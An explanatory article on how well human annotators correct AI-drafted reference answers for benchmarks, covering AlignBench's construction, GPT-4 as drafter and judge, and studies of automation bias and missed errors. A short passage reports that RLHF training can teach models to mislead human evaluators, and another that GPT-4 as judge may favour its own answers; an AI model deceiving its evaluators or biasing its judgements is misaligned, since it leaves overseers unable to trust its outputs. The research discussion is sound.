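# How reliable are people at correcting AI-drafted reference answers for benchmarks?

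## What is a machine-drafted, human-corrected reference answer?

A machine-drafted, human-corrected reference answer is a language model's answer to a benchmark question, reviewed and revised by a person. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare language models. Whoever runs the benchmark scores a new model by comparing its answers with the reference answers. "Draft-and-correct" refers to this way of making reference answers. The drafter is the model that writes the first version, and the annotator is the person who corrects it, who may be a crowdworker or a specialist.

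Many well-known benchmarks did not need machine-drafted reference answers. The 15,908 questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, came from exams and textbooks, and people wrote the roughly 8,000 school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The correct answer is a letter in MMLU and a number in GSM8K, so a short program can count the matches.

Developers train chat models to follow instructions and satisfy users. Researchers call the resulting answers aligned responses. These are open-ended answers, often several paragraphs long, to requests such as "explain this clause" or "write a speech for my sister's wedding". Many different answers to such a request would be good, so a program can't grade them by matching them word for word against a key. Benchmark makers therefore turned to LLM judges, which are language models that grade another model's answer, often with access to the reference answer.

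Researchers then use the reference as "ground truth," their term for the answer scored as correct in a benchmark, though it can differ from the answer that is in fact correct. An annotator who accepts or changes a draft is estimating the right answer, and the estimate can be wrong.

### Why AlignBench used drafts

For open-ended answers, the practice goes back at least to AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark of 683 questions that first appeared in late 2023. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2024) describe its construction in *AlignBench*. Most of them worked at Tsinghua University or Zhipu AI, the company that develops the ChatGLM models.

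They took their questions from the traffic of an online chat service and from hard problems that researchers wrote. They kept questions that set a definite task, read clearly, would trouble most models and contained nothing sensitive. The final set has eight categories:

| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| Professional knowledge | 124 |
| Task-oriented role play | 116 |
| Mathematics | 112 |
| Logical reasoning | 92 |
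| Writing | 75 |
| Fundamental language tasks | 68 |
| Chinese language and culture | 58 |
| Open-ended advice and opinion | 38 |

Liu and colleagues originally planned to have people write the references, but in a preliminary trial annotators found it "quite challenging" to answer such questions from scratch. This is unsurprising, since the professional knowledge questions alone range from physics, medicine and law to music and sport. Liu and colleagues instead had GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, write an answer to each question, and asked the annotators to review and revise it.

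Cost also favored machine drafting. Liu and colleagues wanted to automate benchmark building as much as possible so that developers would get feedback in time to use it, and they mention the high expense of collecting human preferences as an obstacle to evaluating chat models. They don't report how much time or money drafting saved, but checking a long answer instead of writing it must save a good deal of work.

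Whether correcting a draft also produces a correct reference depends on how much easier it is to check an answer than to write one. For some questions, checking is much easier. In one AlignBench mathematics question, the task is to find the colour of the 600th bead on a string that repeats two red, three green and four yellow beads. The reference answer is yellow, because 600 divided by 9 leaves a remainder of 6 and the sixth bead in the pattern is yellow. A reader can confirm this in a minute. A draft on a point of contract law can be harder to check, because an annotator may need much the same knowledge to spot a mistake as to write the answer unaided.

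Liu and colleagues say they gave annotators drafts because the questions were too hard for the annotators to answer alone, which adds to this worry. They also acknowledge that many of the questions are hard "even for GPT-4", and that leading models such as GPT-4, without special tuning for Chinese, would fail on questions about Chinese culture and history. On the hardest questions, then, the draft was likely to be wrong, and the annotator checking it could not easily have produced the right answer. The paper does not report how many annotators read each draft or how many drafts they changed.

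After the correction, Liu and colleagues filtered the questions for difficulty. They had three weaker models (GPT-3.5-turbo, ChatGLM and SparkDesk) answer the questions and GPT-4 score the answers, then discarded the half of the questions with the highest average scores. This may have favored questions with wrong references. The paper leaves unclear whether GPT-4 was given the references at this stage. If it was, right answers to those questions would have scored low, so the questions would have seemed difficult and been kept.

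### The evidence behind a reference

The main safeguard was a web search, which Liu and colleagues required for questions they call knowledge-intensive. Annotators had to record the URL of each page they used, along with a quotation from it. Liu and colleagues report that these questions make up 66.5% of the benchmark. That is 454 of the 683 questions, which matches the combined size of five categories: professional knowledge, mathematics, logical reasoning, fundamental language tasks, and Chinese language and culture. If those are the five, the other 229 reference answers, for writing, role play and advice, depend on the annotator's judgement of the draft, with no outside source required.

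The first public data file had no field for this evidence, so users could not see what supported a reference answer. The project's README, *AlignBench* (2023), from the Tsinghua group THUDM, lists five fields for each item: an identifier, a category, a subcategory, the question and the reference. Version 1.1 later added manual corrections and source evidence for factual answers, according to SourcePulse's *AlignBench*, a summary of the repository. The summary gives no count of the references that changed.

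The scores in the August 2024 conference paper were most likely computed with the reference answers as they stood before the manual corrections. The paper presents the evidence requirement as part of how the benchmark was made, but its scores for all 17 models match, to two decimal places, those in the README that documents the five-field file. Someone who runs a new model on version 1.1 and compares the result with the paper's table may therefore be comparing scores based on different reference answers.

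People do make such comparisons. A revised preprint of *AlignBench* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2023) lists ChatGLM, Qwen, DeepSeek, Yi, Baichuan and Abab among the model families whose developers have used the benchmark. Researchers were still using it in 2026, when they cited gains of 2% to 12% on AlignBench as evidence that a new Chinese training dataset had improved Qwen models.

### A reference worth eight points

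In AlignBench the judge is also GPT-4. It receives the question, the model's answer and the reference, and its instructions set out an order of work. It first compares the answer with the reference and points out shortcomings. It then marks several dimensions, which for a reasoning question are factual correctness, user satisfaction, logical coherence and completeness. Last, it gives an overall mark from 1 to 10, in which correctness and user satisfaction weigh most. The instructions fix the meaning of the marks:

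| Overall mark | When the judge should give it |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The answer is irrelevant, harmful or substantially wrong on the facts |
| 3–4 | No serious error, but low quality; the user's need goes unmet |
| 5–6 | Broadly meets the need, with weak spots |
| 7–8 | Close to the reference in quality |
| 9–10 | Significantly better than the reference |

The instructions also set the reference's own score at 8, which Liu and colleagues call a scoring pivot. They introduced the pivot and the bands because GPT-4, when given a more general prompt, gave 9s and 10s more readily than human raters did.

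Because of the pivot, the judge uses the reference both as a source of facts and as the standard for a good answer. A thin reference therefore makes it easier to score an 8, and a wrong one can push a correct answer into the lowest band. Liu and colleagues found at least one case in which GPT-4, acting as judge, followed a wrong reference even though it answered correctly when asked the question directly.

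How far does one reference move a model's total? The published table allows a rough calculation. The overall score is the mean of a reasoning half and a language half. Mathematics and logical reasoning make up the reasoning half, so each counts for a quarter of the total, and the six language categories count for a twelfth each. Suppose that a wrong reference in logical reasoning costs a correct model six points, from 8 down to 2, and that a category score is the plain mean of its questions. The overall score then falls by

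$$\frac{6}{92 \times 4} \approx 0.016.$$

The same mistake in professional knowledge costs $6/(124 \times 12)$, or about 0.004.

These amounts are small, but models' scores are sometimes close. ChatGLM-turbo has 6.24, for example, and Baidu's ERNIE Bot has 6.14. About six or seven wrong logic references would close that gap if ChatGLM-turbo lost six points on each and ERNIE Bot lost none. That is an extreme case, but in general a wrong reference takes points from models that answer correctly and gives points to models that share the drafter's mistake. This is a systematic error, and averaging over repeated runs does not remove it, because every run grades every model against the same stored answer.

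### GPT-4 as drafter, judge and contestant

GPT-4 wrote the draft reference answers, scored the answers in the difficulty filter and judged the final answers. Two versions of GPT-4 were also among the models tested, and they ranked first and second. gpt-4-1106-preview scored 8.01 and gpt-4-0613 scored 7.53, while ChatGLM-turbo came third with 6.24. The judge was gpt-4-0613, so it also scored its own answers. The paper does not specify which version wrote the drafts.

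GPT-4 was very probably the strongest model in the group, so its first place is no surprise, but the size of its lead is harder to interpret. A model that resembles the drafter may choose the same facts, order and level of detail as the reference, and a judge told to look for closeness to the reference may reward that. The filter could also have widened the lead, since it removed the questions on which GPT-3.5-turbo, ChatGLM and SparkDesk did best, and models from all three families were in the comparison.

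Some evidence on the judge's part in this comes from a second set of marks. The AlignBench team also built its own judge model, CritiqueLLM, and THUDM published its scores for the same 17 models:

| Model | GPT-4 as judge | CritiqueLLM as judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 8.01 | 7.58 | −0.43 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 7.53 | 6.83 | −0.70 |
| ChatGLM-turbo | 6.24 | 6.36 | +0.12 |
| ERNIE Bot | 6.14 | 5.91 | −0.23 |
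| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | 6.08 | 5.68 | −0.40 |

The order at the top stays the same, but the lead of gpt-4-0613 over ChatGLM-turbo shrinks from 1.29 points to 0.47. Of all 17 models, gpt-4-0613 loses the most, and it is the one that had been judging itself. This would fit with GPT-4 favouring its own answers, a bias that Liu and colleagues list among the known weaknesses of LLM judges. But some of the people who made CritiqueLLM also made ChatGLM, so a bias in CritiqueLLM towards ChatGLM could also produce this pattern.

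Changing the judge also leaves the drafter's influence unchanged, because both judges used the same references. The human raters whose marks Liu and colleagues used to validate the judge also had these references, with instructions to rate each answer by its reference.

The drafter's advantage seems to have had limits. On Chinese language and culture, gpt-4-0613 scored 6.93 and ERNIE Bot scored 7.60, even with GPT-4 as the judge. On open-ended advice, ChatGLM-turbo scored 8.16 and gpt-4-0613 scored 7.42. Either the annotators had heavily revised the drafts for those references, or the judge rewarded qualities that the references lacked. We can't tell which from the published scores.

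The newer GPT-4 model also averaged 8.29 across the six language categories, above the 8 assigned to the reference. By the judge's scores, a model was already writing better answers than the human-corrected references in 2023. A reference can still be used to catch factual errors in such a model's answers, but it is little use as a standard of quality.

### The clarinet and the saxophone

Liu and colleagues print one knowledge-intensive item in full, with its evidence, to show what the annotators recorded. The item is a question about whether the soprano clarinet and the soprano saxophone are in the same key. The model should name the shared key, or each instrument's key if they differ.

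The key of a wind instrument is the note that sounds when the player plays a written C, so on a B flat instrument a written C sounds as the B flat below it. The annotator recorded two passages from Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia. According to the first, the common clarinets are in B flat, A and C, and all three are soprano clarinets. According to the second, the soprano and tenor saxophones are in B flat. The reference answer is therefore that the keys differ, with the soprano clarinet usually in B flat, A or C and the soprano saxophone usually in B flat.

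The facts are all correct, but the conclusion is open to dispute. By far the most common soprano clarinet is in B flat, and it is the instrument people mean when they just say "clarinet". The usual soprano saxophone is also in B flat, so a clarinettist could fairly answer "yes, both are in B flat".

The disagreement arises because the question could be about two families of instruments or about the two instruments a person is likely to come across. If it is about the families, the clarinet comes in three keys and the saxophone in one, so they differ, but the two everyday instruments are the same. The annotator chose the family reading, which is defensible because the encyclopedia passage names three soprano clarinets and a fuller answer is often better. But the reference answer counts the less common clarinets while omitting soprano saxophones in C, which are rare but do exist.

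The choice could change a tested model's score by several points. An answer of "Different" that lists the three clarinet keys agrees with the reference and should score 7 or 8. An answer of "The same, B flat" contradicts the reference in the first sentence, and a judge that follows its instructions could well treat that as a substantial factual error and give it a 1 or a 2. A reference that set out both readings would have avoided this problem.

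The evidence requirement was met here, but it did not help. The quotations establish which keys the instruments come in, but not which instruments the question is about. The ground truth depended on the latter.

An outsider also can't tell whether GPT-4 or the annotator made the choice. GPT-4 may have written "different" and the annotator kept it, or GPT-4 may have written "the same" and the annotator, using the encyclopedia, changed it. The printed example and the README's data format both include the finished reference but not the draft. Without the drafts, nobody can count how many wrong answers the annotators left uncorrected or how many right ones they changed.

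## Why do people find long chatbot answers hard to judge?

A long chatbot answer makes many separate claims, and a person who corrects it has to find every false one. Suppose a draft contains three false claims and a reader catches each with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The probability of catching all three is

$$0.8^3 = 0.512,$$

so even this careful reader leaves an error in the draft about half the time. To catch all three 90% of the time, the reader would need to catch each one with a probability of about 0.97.

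The same reader would almost always notice that something was wrong, since the chance of missing all three errors is only $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. Rejecting a bad answer is therefore much easier than correcting it. The errors are probably not caught independently, because a reader who is tired or unfamiliar with the subject will tend to miss several together. In the extreme case, where a reader catches either all three errors or none, the chance of a clean draft rises to 80%, but the chance of missing everything rises to 20%.

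A longer answer also contains more true claims that a reader might wrongly doubt. If a draft contains 20 true claims and the reader independently doubts each with probability 0.05, the reader will doubt at least one of them 64% of the time.

Length is only one source of difficulty. The 0.8 itself is lower when the draft leaves something out, sounds more confident than it should, rests on reasoning the reader has to redo, or covers a subject the reader doesn't know.

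### Fifty minutes on a piece of code

Researchers have measured how many errors people miss by having them judge answers with known errors, which the researchers had planted or someone else had already found. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used both kinds of error, in Python code that ChatGPT had written.

McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. Other contractors from the same pool, which OpenAI also used for training ChatGPT, then reviewed the code. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes per review. They could run the code and consult manuals. Even so, both ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model the researchers had trained to write critiques, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers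 did.

One of their examples shows how a bug can be easy to miss. A user asked for a function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir". This works in ordinary tests, but the function would also open files in a different folder called /safedir2, because their paths start with the same characters.

McAleese and colleagues read the human reviews to find out why people did worse. They thought the main reason was that contractors made fewer comments. Some contractors also didn't know a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to spot.

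The bugs were deliberately harder to catch than usual. The contractors who planted them had to check that a model critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The bugs that earlier annotators had found in real ChatGPT answers were easier, as expected, since a person had already caught each of them once. The catch rate for errors in ordinary drafts probably lies between the rates for these two sets.

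In a second condition, the contractors' forms already contained CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. Their reviews covered serious problems more fully than reviews by contractors working alone, but also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. CriticGPT alone produced even more of these false alarms. In the /safedir example, it correctly flagged the hole, but it also flagged the code for opening the file only for reading, although the user had not asked for anything else.

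False alarms matter because someone has to check each one. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe tuning a later OpenAI code reviewer to miss slightly more real bugs in return for fewer false alarms. They reasoned that people stop using a reviewer that wastes their time.

People miss errors outside code as well. McAleese and colleagues ran a critic over ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that one annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique in hand. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the critique had found something serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second annotators re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave only 6% a similarly poor rating. Part of this gap comes from selection, because the first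 group saw only answers the critic had flagged. Persuasive but mistaken critiques could also have led some annotators to lower ratings that were fair.

McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two solutions to a competitive programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose the right one and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and critiques gave no significant help with the hardest code.

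### What the draft leaves out

An annotator can look up a false statement, but to notice an omission they have to know what the answer should have contained. Figuring that out is much of the work of writing the answer. For example, the AlignBench reference on clarinets and saxophones reads well even though it omits the soprano saxophone in C.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, make this argument about answer keys that list every acceptable answer. They planted errors in such keys and had language models look for them. The models found wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

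LLM judges have the same trouble with longer texts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested them on clinical notes like those AI tools now draft from recordings of consultations. They paired each flawed note with a correct version and measured how often the judges scored the flawed one lower. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50%. The judges scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing.

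It is less clear that people share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the plain errors. But physicians know what a message to a patient should cover, while a crowdworker reading a draft on contract law may not know what belongs in it.

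McAleese and colleagues provide some evidence that people find completeness hard to judge. When contractors rated critiques of code, they agreed much more often about whether a critique mentioned a particular bug, which they had been shown, than about whether it had missed any serious problem.

People can also disagree about whether an omission is an error. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes that found six omissions. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for the same cases, and 58% of those notes left out the same item.

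### Confident answers get an easier ride

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested whether assertive wording hides factual errors. They had five models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For most of the answers, a hidden instruction told the model to write in an assertive, cautious, complex or simple style. Crowdworkers then marked the errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The three researchers carefully marked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rate.

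Leaving out answers in which the model refused the request, the two groups marked these shares as factually wrong:

| Style requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers' rate was far below the researchers' in almost every style. It was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but less than a tenth for assertive ones. The crowdworkers thought the assertive answers were better than the ordinary ones, while the researchers found them slightly worse.

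The gap between the two groups is too large to be due to chance, but the evidence for an effect of style comes from few answers. If each style had an equal share of the 1,500 answers, the crowdworkers marked about 13 ordinary answers and about 7 assertive ones as factually wrong. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they had fewer facts to get wrong. In addition, the researchers knew what they were testing for. Still, Hosking and colleagues found the same pattern when they grouped the answers by how assertive other crowdworkers thought they were, rather than by the instructions.

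Haste may explain some of the missed errors. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for each pair of answers checked, and median pay across their experiments was just over £13 an hour, which suggests that a typical pair took less than three minutes. That is little time to check two answers for seven kinds of error.

First impressions seem to matter too. In some of the pairs, Hosking and colleagues included an answer that a model had written to a different question. The crowdworkers marked these off-topic answers as factually wrong more often, even though their facts were no more likely to be wrong. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators decide early whether an answer is good, and that this affects whether they see errors in it. The same habit would favor a fluent draft, because a reader who already likes it has less reason to check its facts.

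The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) favoured dense answers with many references, even when the references were of doubtful quality, and missed contradictions and factual errors in the dense text. Training on human approval can make the problem worse, because a model may learn to convince people without getting better at the task, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

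### Reasoning that the reader has to redo

To check a proof, a reader has to work through its steps, and one wrong step can invalidate it even when the conclusion is true. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) is a collection of model-written proofs that expert judges labelled correct or incorrect. The judges saw a reference solution when one existed, and after the first few hundred proofs they also had a model's summary of possible issues, which they said made them faster and more accurate.

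The judges could flag a verdict as uncertain but did so for fewer than 3% of the proofs. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), a paper on AI in mathematical research, puts the accuracy of the corpus's human graders at 90.4%. If that rate holds across the corpus, the judges were wrong about roughly one proof in ten, at least three times as often as they said they were unsure. Asking annotators to flag doubtful items will therefore miss many of their mistakes.

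Longer proofs seem to be harder still. In *GTBench* (2026), a benchmark on graph theory, experts who graded long proofs agreed only moderately. One pair of experts scored 0.57 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, and an expert and an LLM judge scored around 0.5. The models often began the right argument and reached the key intermediate step but failed to finish the proof. One proof required four odd cycles (closed loops with an odd number of edges), and the models consistently failed to complete the construction. A reader who has followed such a proof to the key step may well assume that the rest is routine.

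### Do experts judge better than crowdworkers?

Within their own field, experts do notice errors without help. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists assessed a model's answers to questions about scholarly papers. All ten found incorrect answers before they had seen any list of error types. Some errors, such as a confusion between two technical concepts, took knowledge of the subject to spot. The specialists did not find notably more incorrect answers when they were later given a checklist. This is encouraging, but nobody had planted the errors, so we don't know how many the specialists missed.

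Crowdworkers can agree with one another and still disagree with experts. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares the two groups on SummEval, a dataset of machine-written summaries that both had rated. The average rating from four crowdworkers predicted the fifth's rating with a correlation of 0.61 to 0.63, but the correlation between the crowd's overall ratings and the experts' was only 0.068.

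Carelessness cannot explain why the crowdworkers' ratings differed from the experts', because careless raters would not agree with each other so well. Their ratings also barely correlated with the length of the summaries. Whatever the crowdworkers were rating, they did it consistently, so hiring more of them would not have brought their average closer to the experts' view.

Experts also miss many errors. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, had an AI judge score teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They changed some of the scores by at least two points, warned 12 experts that the AI could be wrong, and showed them the scores. The experts, who all had a degree and teaching experience, disagreed with 44% of the changed scores and 10% of the correct ones.

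Dong and colleagues changed up to three scores per video. An expert who catches 44% of changed scores would find all three only about 9% of the time, again assuming each catch is independent. Scores for teaching quality are more debatable than facts, and the experts agreed only modestly with each other before they saw the AI's ratings. But Dong and colleagues also removed the planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video, which should have made the task easier.

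The experts caught 29% of the changed scores that were off by two points and 55% of those that were off by four. Annotators may therefore miss a larger share of the errors in drafts from stronger models, because those drafts probably contain fewer large errors and the remaining ones are subtle.

One of the videos, about meiosis (the cell division that produces eggs and sperm), contained a factual error. The narrator said that DNA replication takes place in prophase I, but the cell copies its DNA before division begins. The AI judge caught the mistake, while all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first rated the video. One of them commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

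The 12 were experts in teaching, but judging the answer required a biologist. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, argue that even the best experts know only one narrow area, so there may be no single person who can judge the answer to a question that spans several fields. Experience within a field also matters. When six emergency physicians worked from AI drafts, only the least experienced left in a procedure that the model had invented.

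### What people can still check

Some faults are easy to see. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, agreement between crowdworkers was 0.94 on whether a model had refused a request, compared with 0.64 on whether its answer contained a factual error. When one answer in a pair had been written for a different question, the crowdworkers rated it lower more than 97% of the time. So annotators can be trusted to reject a draft that refuses the task or goes off topic.

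Checking is also easier when there is a result to test, as in the AlignBench bead puzzle. Trębacz and colleagues point out that writing a correct code change may take a broad search, while one well-chosen test is often enough to prove a change wrong. But the test covers only the result, and a reference answer usually contains an explanation that someone still has to read.

People often make mistakes even when they check an answer one sentence at a time. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 crowdworkers checked single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The researchers chose sentences over whole answers partly because their truth was easier to establish. Working alone with a web search, the crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote raised this to 80.6%, but an AI rater with a search engine reached 87.7%.

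The crowdworkers got through about 25 sentences an hour. At that speed, a 20-sentence answer takes some 48 minutes, about as long as McAleese and colleagues' reviewers spent on a piece of code. And if a person judges each sentence correctly with a probability of 0.751, independently, the chance of getting all the sentences right in an answer of just ten is

$$0.751^{10} \approx 0.06.$$

Crowdworkers did better than the AI rater on the 280 of 1,918 test sentences where the rater's confidence was lowest. They were right on 71.3% of these sentences, compared with 60.5% for the AI rater.

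## Do annotators correct what is wrong and leave what is right?

An annotator checking drafts can undercorrect, by accepting a wrong draft, or overcorrect, by rejecting or changing a correct one.

| | The draft is right | The draft is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator accepts it | Correct decision | Undercorrection |
| The annotator rejects it | Overcorrection | Correct decision |

Each mistake has its own rate, with its own denominator:

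$$U = \frac{\text{wrong drafts accepted}}{\text{all wrong drafts}}, \qquad O = \frac{\text{right drafts rejected}}{\text{all right drafts}}.$$

Neither rate means much alone. An annotator who accepts everything never overcorrects, and one who rejects everything never undercorrects. Accuracy, the share of all drafts that the annotator judges correctly, combines the two, but it also depends on the drafter. If a share $w$ of the drafts is wrong, then

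$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - wU - (1-w)O.$$

With a strong drafter, overcorrection can do more damage than undercorrection. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and an annotator accepts 30% of the wrong drafts and rejects 10% of the right ones. Then 30 errors remain, and the annotator changes 90 correct drafts. If all 90 changes introduce mistakes, the corrected set has 120 errors, more than the 100 in the original drafts. Many needless changes are harmless, so this is the worst case. With a weaker drafter that gets 400 of the 1,000 wrong, the same annotator would cut the errors to 180 even in the worst case.

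### Automation bias

The usual psychological explanation for undercorrection is automation bias, which means relying too much on a machine's output and discounting evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of AI-assisted scientific writing, distinguishes two errors it can cause: accepting something false the machine produced and overlooking a problem the machine missed.

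A high undercorrection rate doesn't prove automation bias, because the annotator might have made the same mistake alone. Better evidence comes from varying the suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while looking at ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists gave the correct rating this often:

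| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, but experience made a large difference when it was wrong. A benchmark team that tests its annotators only on good drafts might therefore not notice which of them are better at catching bad ones.

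Other experiments ask people for their own answer before they see the machine's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the AI's side. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and made a right answer wrong in 38 (about 7% of all assessments). Time pressure didn't make the experts follow wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

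*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the public. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of sticking to a wrong answer when the AI was right.

These rates are much lower than the radiologists' failure rates, partly because the 560 pathology assessments include those in which the AI was right or the expert had already made a mistake. But the order of work probably matters too. People who answer before seeing the AI's output keep their own answer if they do nothing, whereas people who start from a draft keep the draft. The teaching experts whom Dong and colleagues tested had also rated the videos before they saw the AI's scores. They revised 17% of their ratings when the AI's score was right and 21% when the researchers had changed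 it, so they kept most of their ratings either way. The same inertia would lead people who start from a draft to undercorrect it.

### Ten tables of emissions

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured both undercorrection and overcorrection in a randomized experiment with 2,784 US crowdworkers. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure "according to the AI" for one year and one type of emission, and the participant had to decide whether it was correct.

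Beck and colleagues wrote the draft figures themselves instead of using an AI, and copied the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. Experts had already established the right values. Company reports divide emissions into Scope 1 (from the company's own operations), Scope 2 (from the electricity it buys) and Scope 3 (from the rest of its supply chain and products), so a draft could quote a number from the table that belonged to the wrong scope.

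Everyone saw the same three tables first, and Beck and colleagues scored only the other seven, of which four had wrong drafts and three had right ones. They varied three conditions at random:

| What they varied | One half | Other half | Effect on the seven scored tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Anyone who rejected a draft had to type the right value | Rejecting was enough | Fewer rejections, of both wrong and right drafts |
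| Early quality | First three drafts all right | First three drafts all wrong | No meaningful effect |
| Pay | £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% | No bonus | No meaningful effect |

Participants judged about 67% of the drafts correctly. Someone who rejected every draft would have scored 57%, because four of the seven drafts were wrong.

People caught some types of mistake much more often than others. They caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of values from the wrong year or scope, but only 31% of breaches of the task's rules, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company. Participants could look up these rules at the bottom of every screen, but they had to understand how a rule applied to the table in front of them.

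The same difficulty led people to reject a correct draft figure for BlackBerry. To recognize that it was correct, participants had to know that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid, and the market-based method uses the company's electricity contracts. Only 21% of participants accepted the figure. Random guessing would have given 50%, so most people had probably misunderstood the table in the same way.

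One confusing question can account for most of an average error rate. Suppose that each of the four wrong drafts had a different one of the mistakes Beck and colleagues used (wrong year, wrong scope, misspelling and broken rule), and that the BlackBerry draft was one of the three right ones. Undercorrection and overcorrection would then both be about a third. The BlackBerry draft would account for about four-fifths of the overcorrection, and participants would have accepted the other two right drafts about 90% of the time. The same annotators would do much worse on a benchmark with more questions like BlackBerry's.

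### When a rejection takes more work

People in the effort condition, who had to type the right value, accepted more of the wrong drafts, as Beck and colleagues had predicted. Oddly, their accuracy was still slightly higher, at 68% against 66%.

This happened because they also rejected fewer right drafts. With four wrong drafts and three right ones, accuracy is $1 - (4U + 3O)/7$, where $U$ is the undercorrection rate and $O$ is the overcorrection rate. If undercorrection had risen by 2 percentage points, for example, a fall of about 7 points in overcorrection would have been enough to raise accuracy by about 2 points. The same two changes would have lowered accuracy by about a point if nine drafts in ten had been wrong, and raised it by more than six points if only one in ten had been wrong.

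The extra work probably made people more cautious. Annotators can click "incorrect" on a vague suspicion, but they need a definite idea of the right answer to type a replacement. This would discourage both mistaken and justified rejections.

The accuracy gain is doubtful, however, because it disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes and time spent. Even after that adjustment, people rejected fewer drafts overall and fewer correct drafts in particular. Beck and colleagues highlight the finding about effort in their abstract, but in the results they call the tendency to avoid work "weak".

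Their accuracy measure also covers only the decision to accept or reject a figure. A participant who rightly rejected a figure got full credit, whatever value they typed in its place. In a reference answer, the replacement matters most because it becomes the ground truth.

The effort gap is likely to be larger for long answers. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues measured it in *Editing with AI* (2025), where nine eye surgeons in India answered patients' questions about cataract surgery. The surgeons wrote some answers from scratch and started from GPT-4o's drafts for others. They spent an average of 52 seconds writing an answer from scratch and 50 seconds on a draft they edited. The overall average of 28 seconds per draft implies that they spent only about 21 seconds on a draft they left alone. Correcting a draft therefore saved them almost no time over writing the answer, while accepting one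 saved about 30 seconds.

### Attitudes, pay and time

Participants' attitude to AI predicted their performance better than any other factor that Beck and colleagues studied. Some participants had answered six questions about AI and automation a week earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with a more favorable view of AI accepted more wrong drafts. The sceptics rejected more drafts, both correct and wrong, but were more accurate overall. The pattern remained after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

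More than half of the participants had not taken the survey. Their results resembled those of the people who liked AI, which suggests that if a benchmark team hires crowdworkers in the usual way, those workers will be fairly trusting of AI. Beck and colleagues also worry about AI researchers who check model output themselves, since these researchers probably like AI more than most people do.

This result does not show that a benchmark should hire sceptics. Researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so some other trait may explain the difference. Most of the drafts in this experiment were also wrong, which favors annotators who are quick to reject. If nine in ten drafts were right, the sceptics' extra overcorrection could outweigh their better error detection.

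The bonus was a weak test of whether pay helps. Participants earned £1.95 for the task, and only one in ten could win the extra £0.75, so the bonus was worth an average of 7.5p per person. Beck and colleagues suggest that it may have been too small, or that people were already doing their best on a hard task. The 31% catch rate for broken rules supports the second explanation, because paying people more doesn't correct a misunderstanding. A large payment for each error found might still have an effect.

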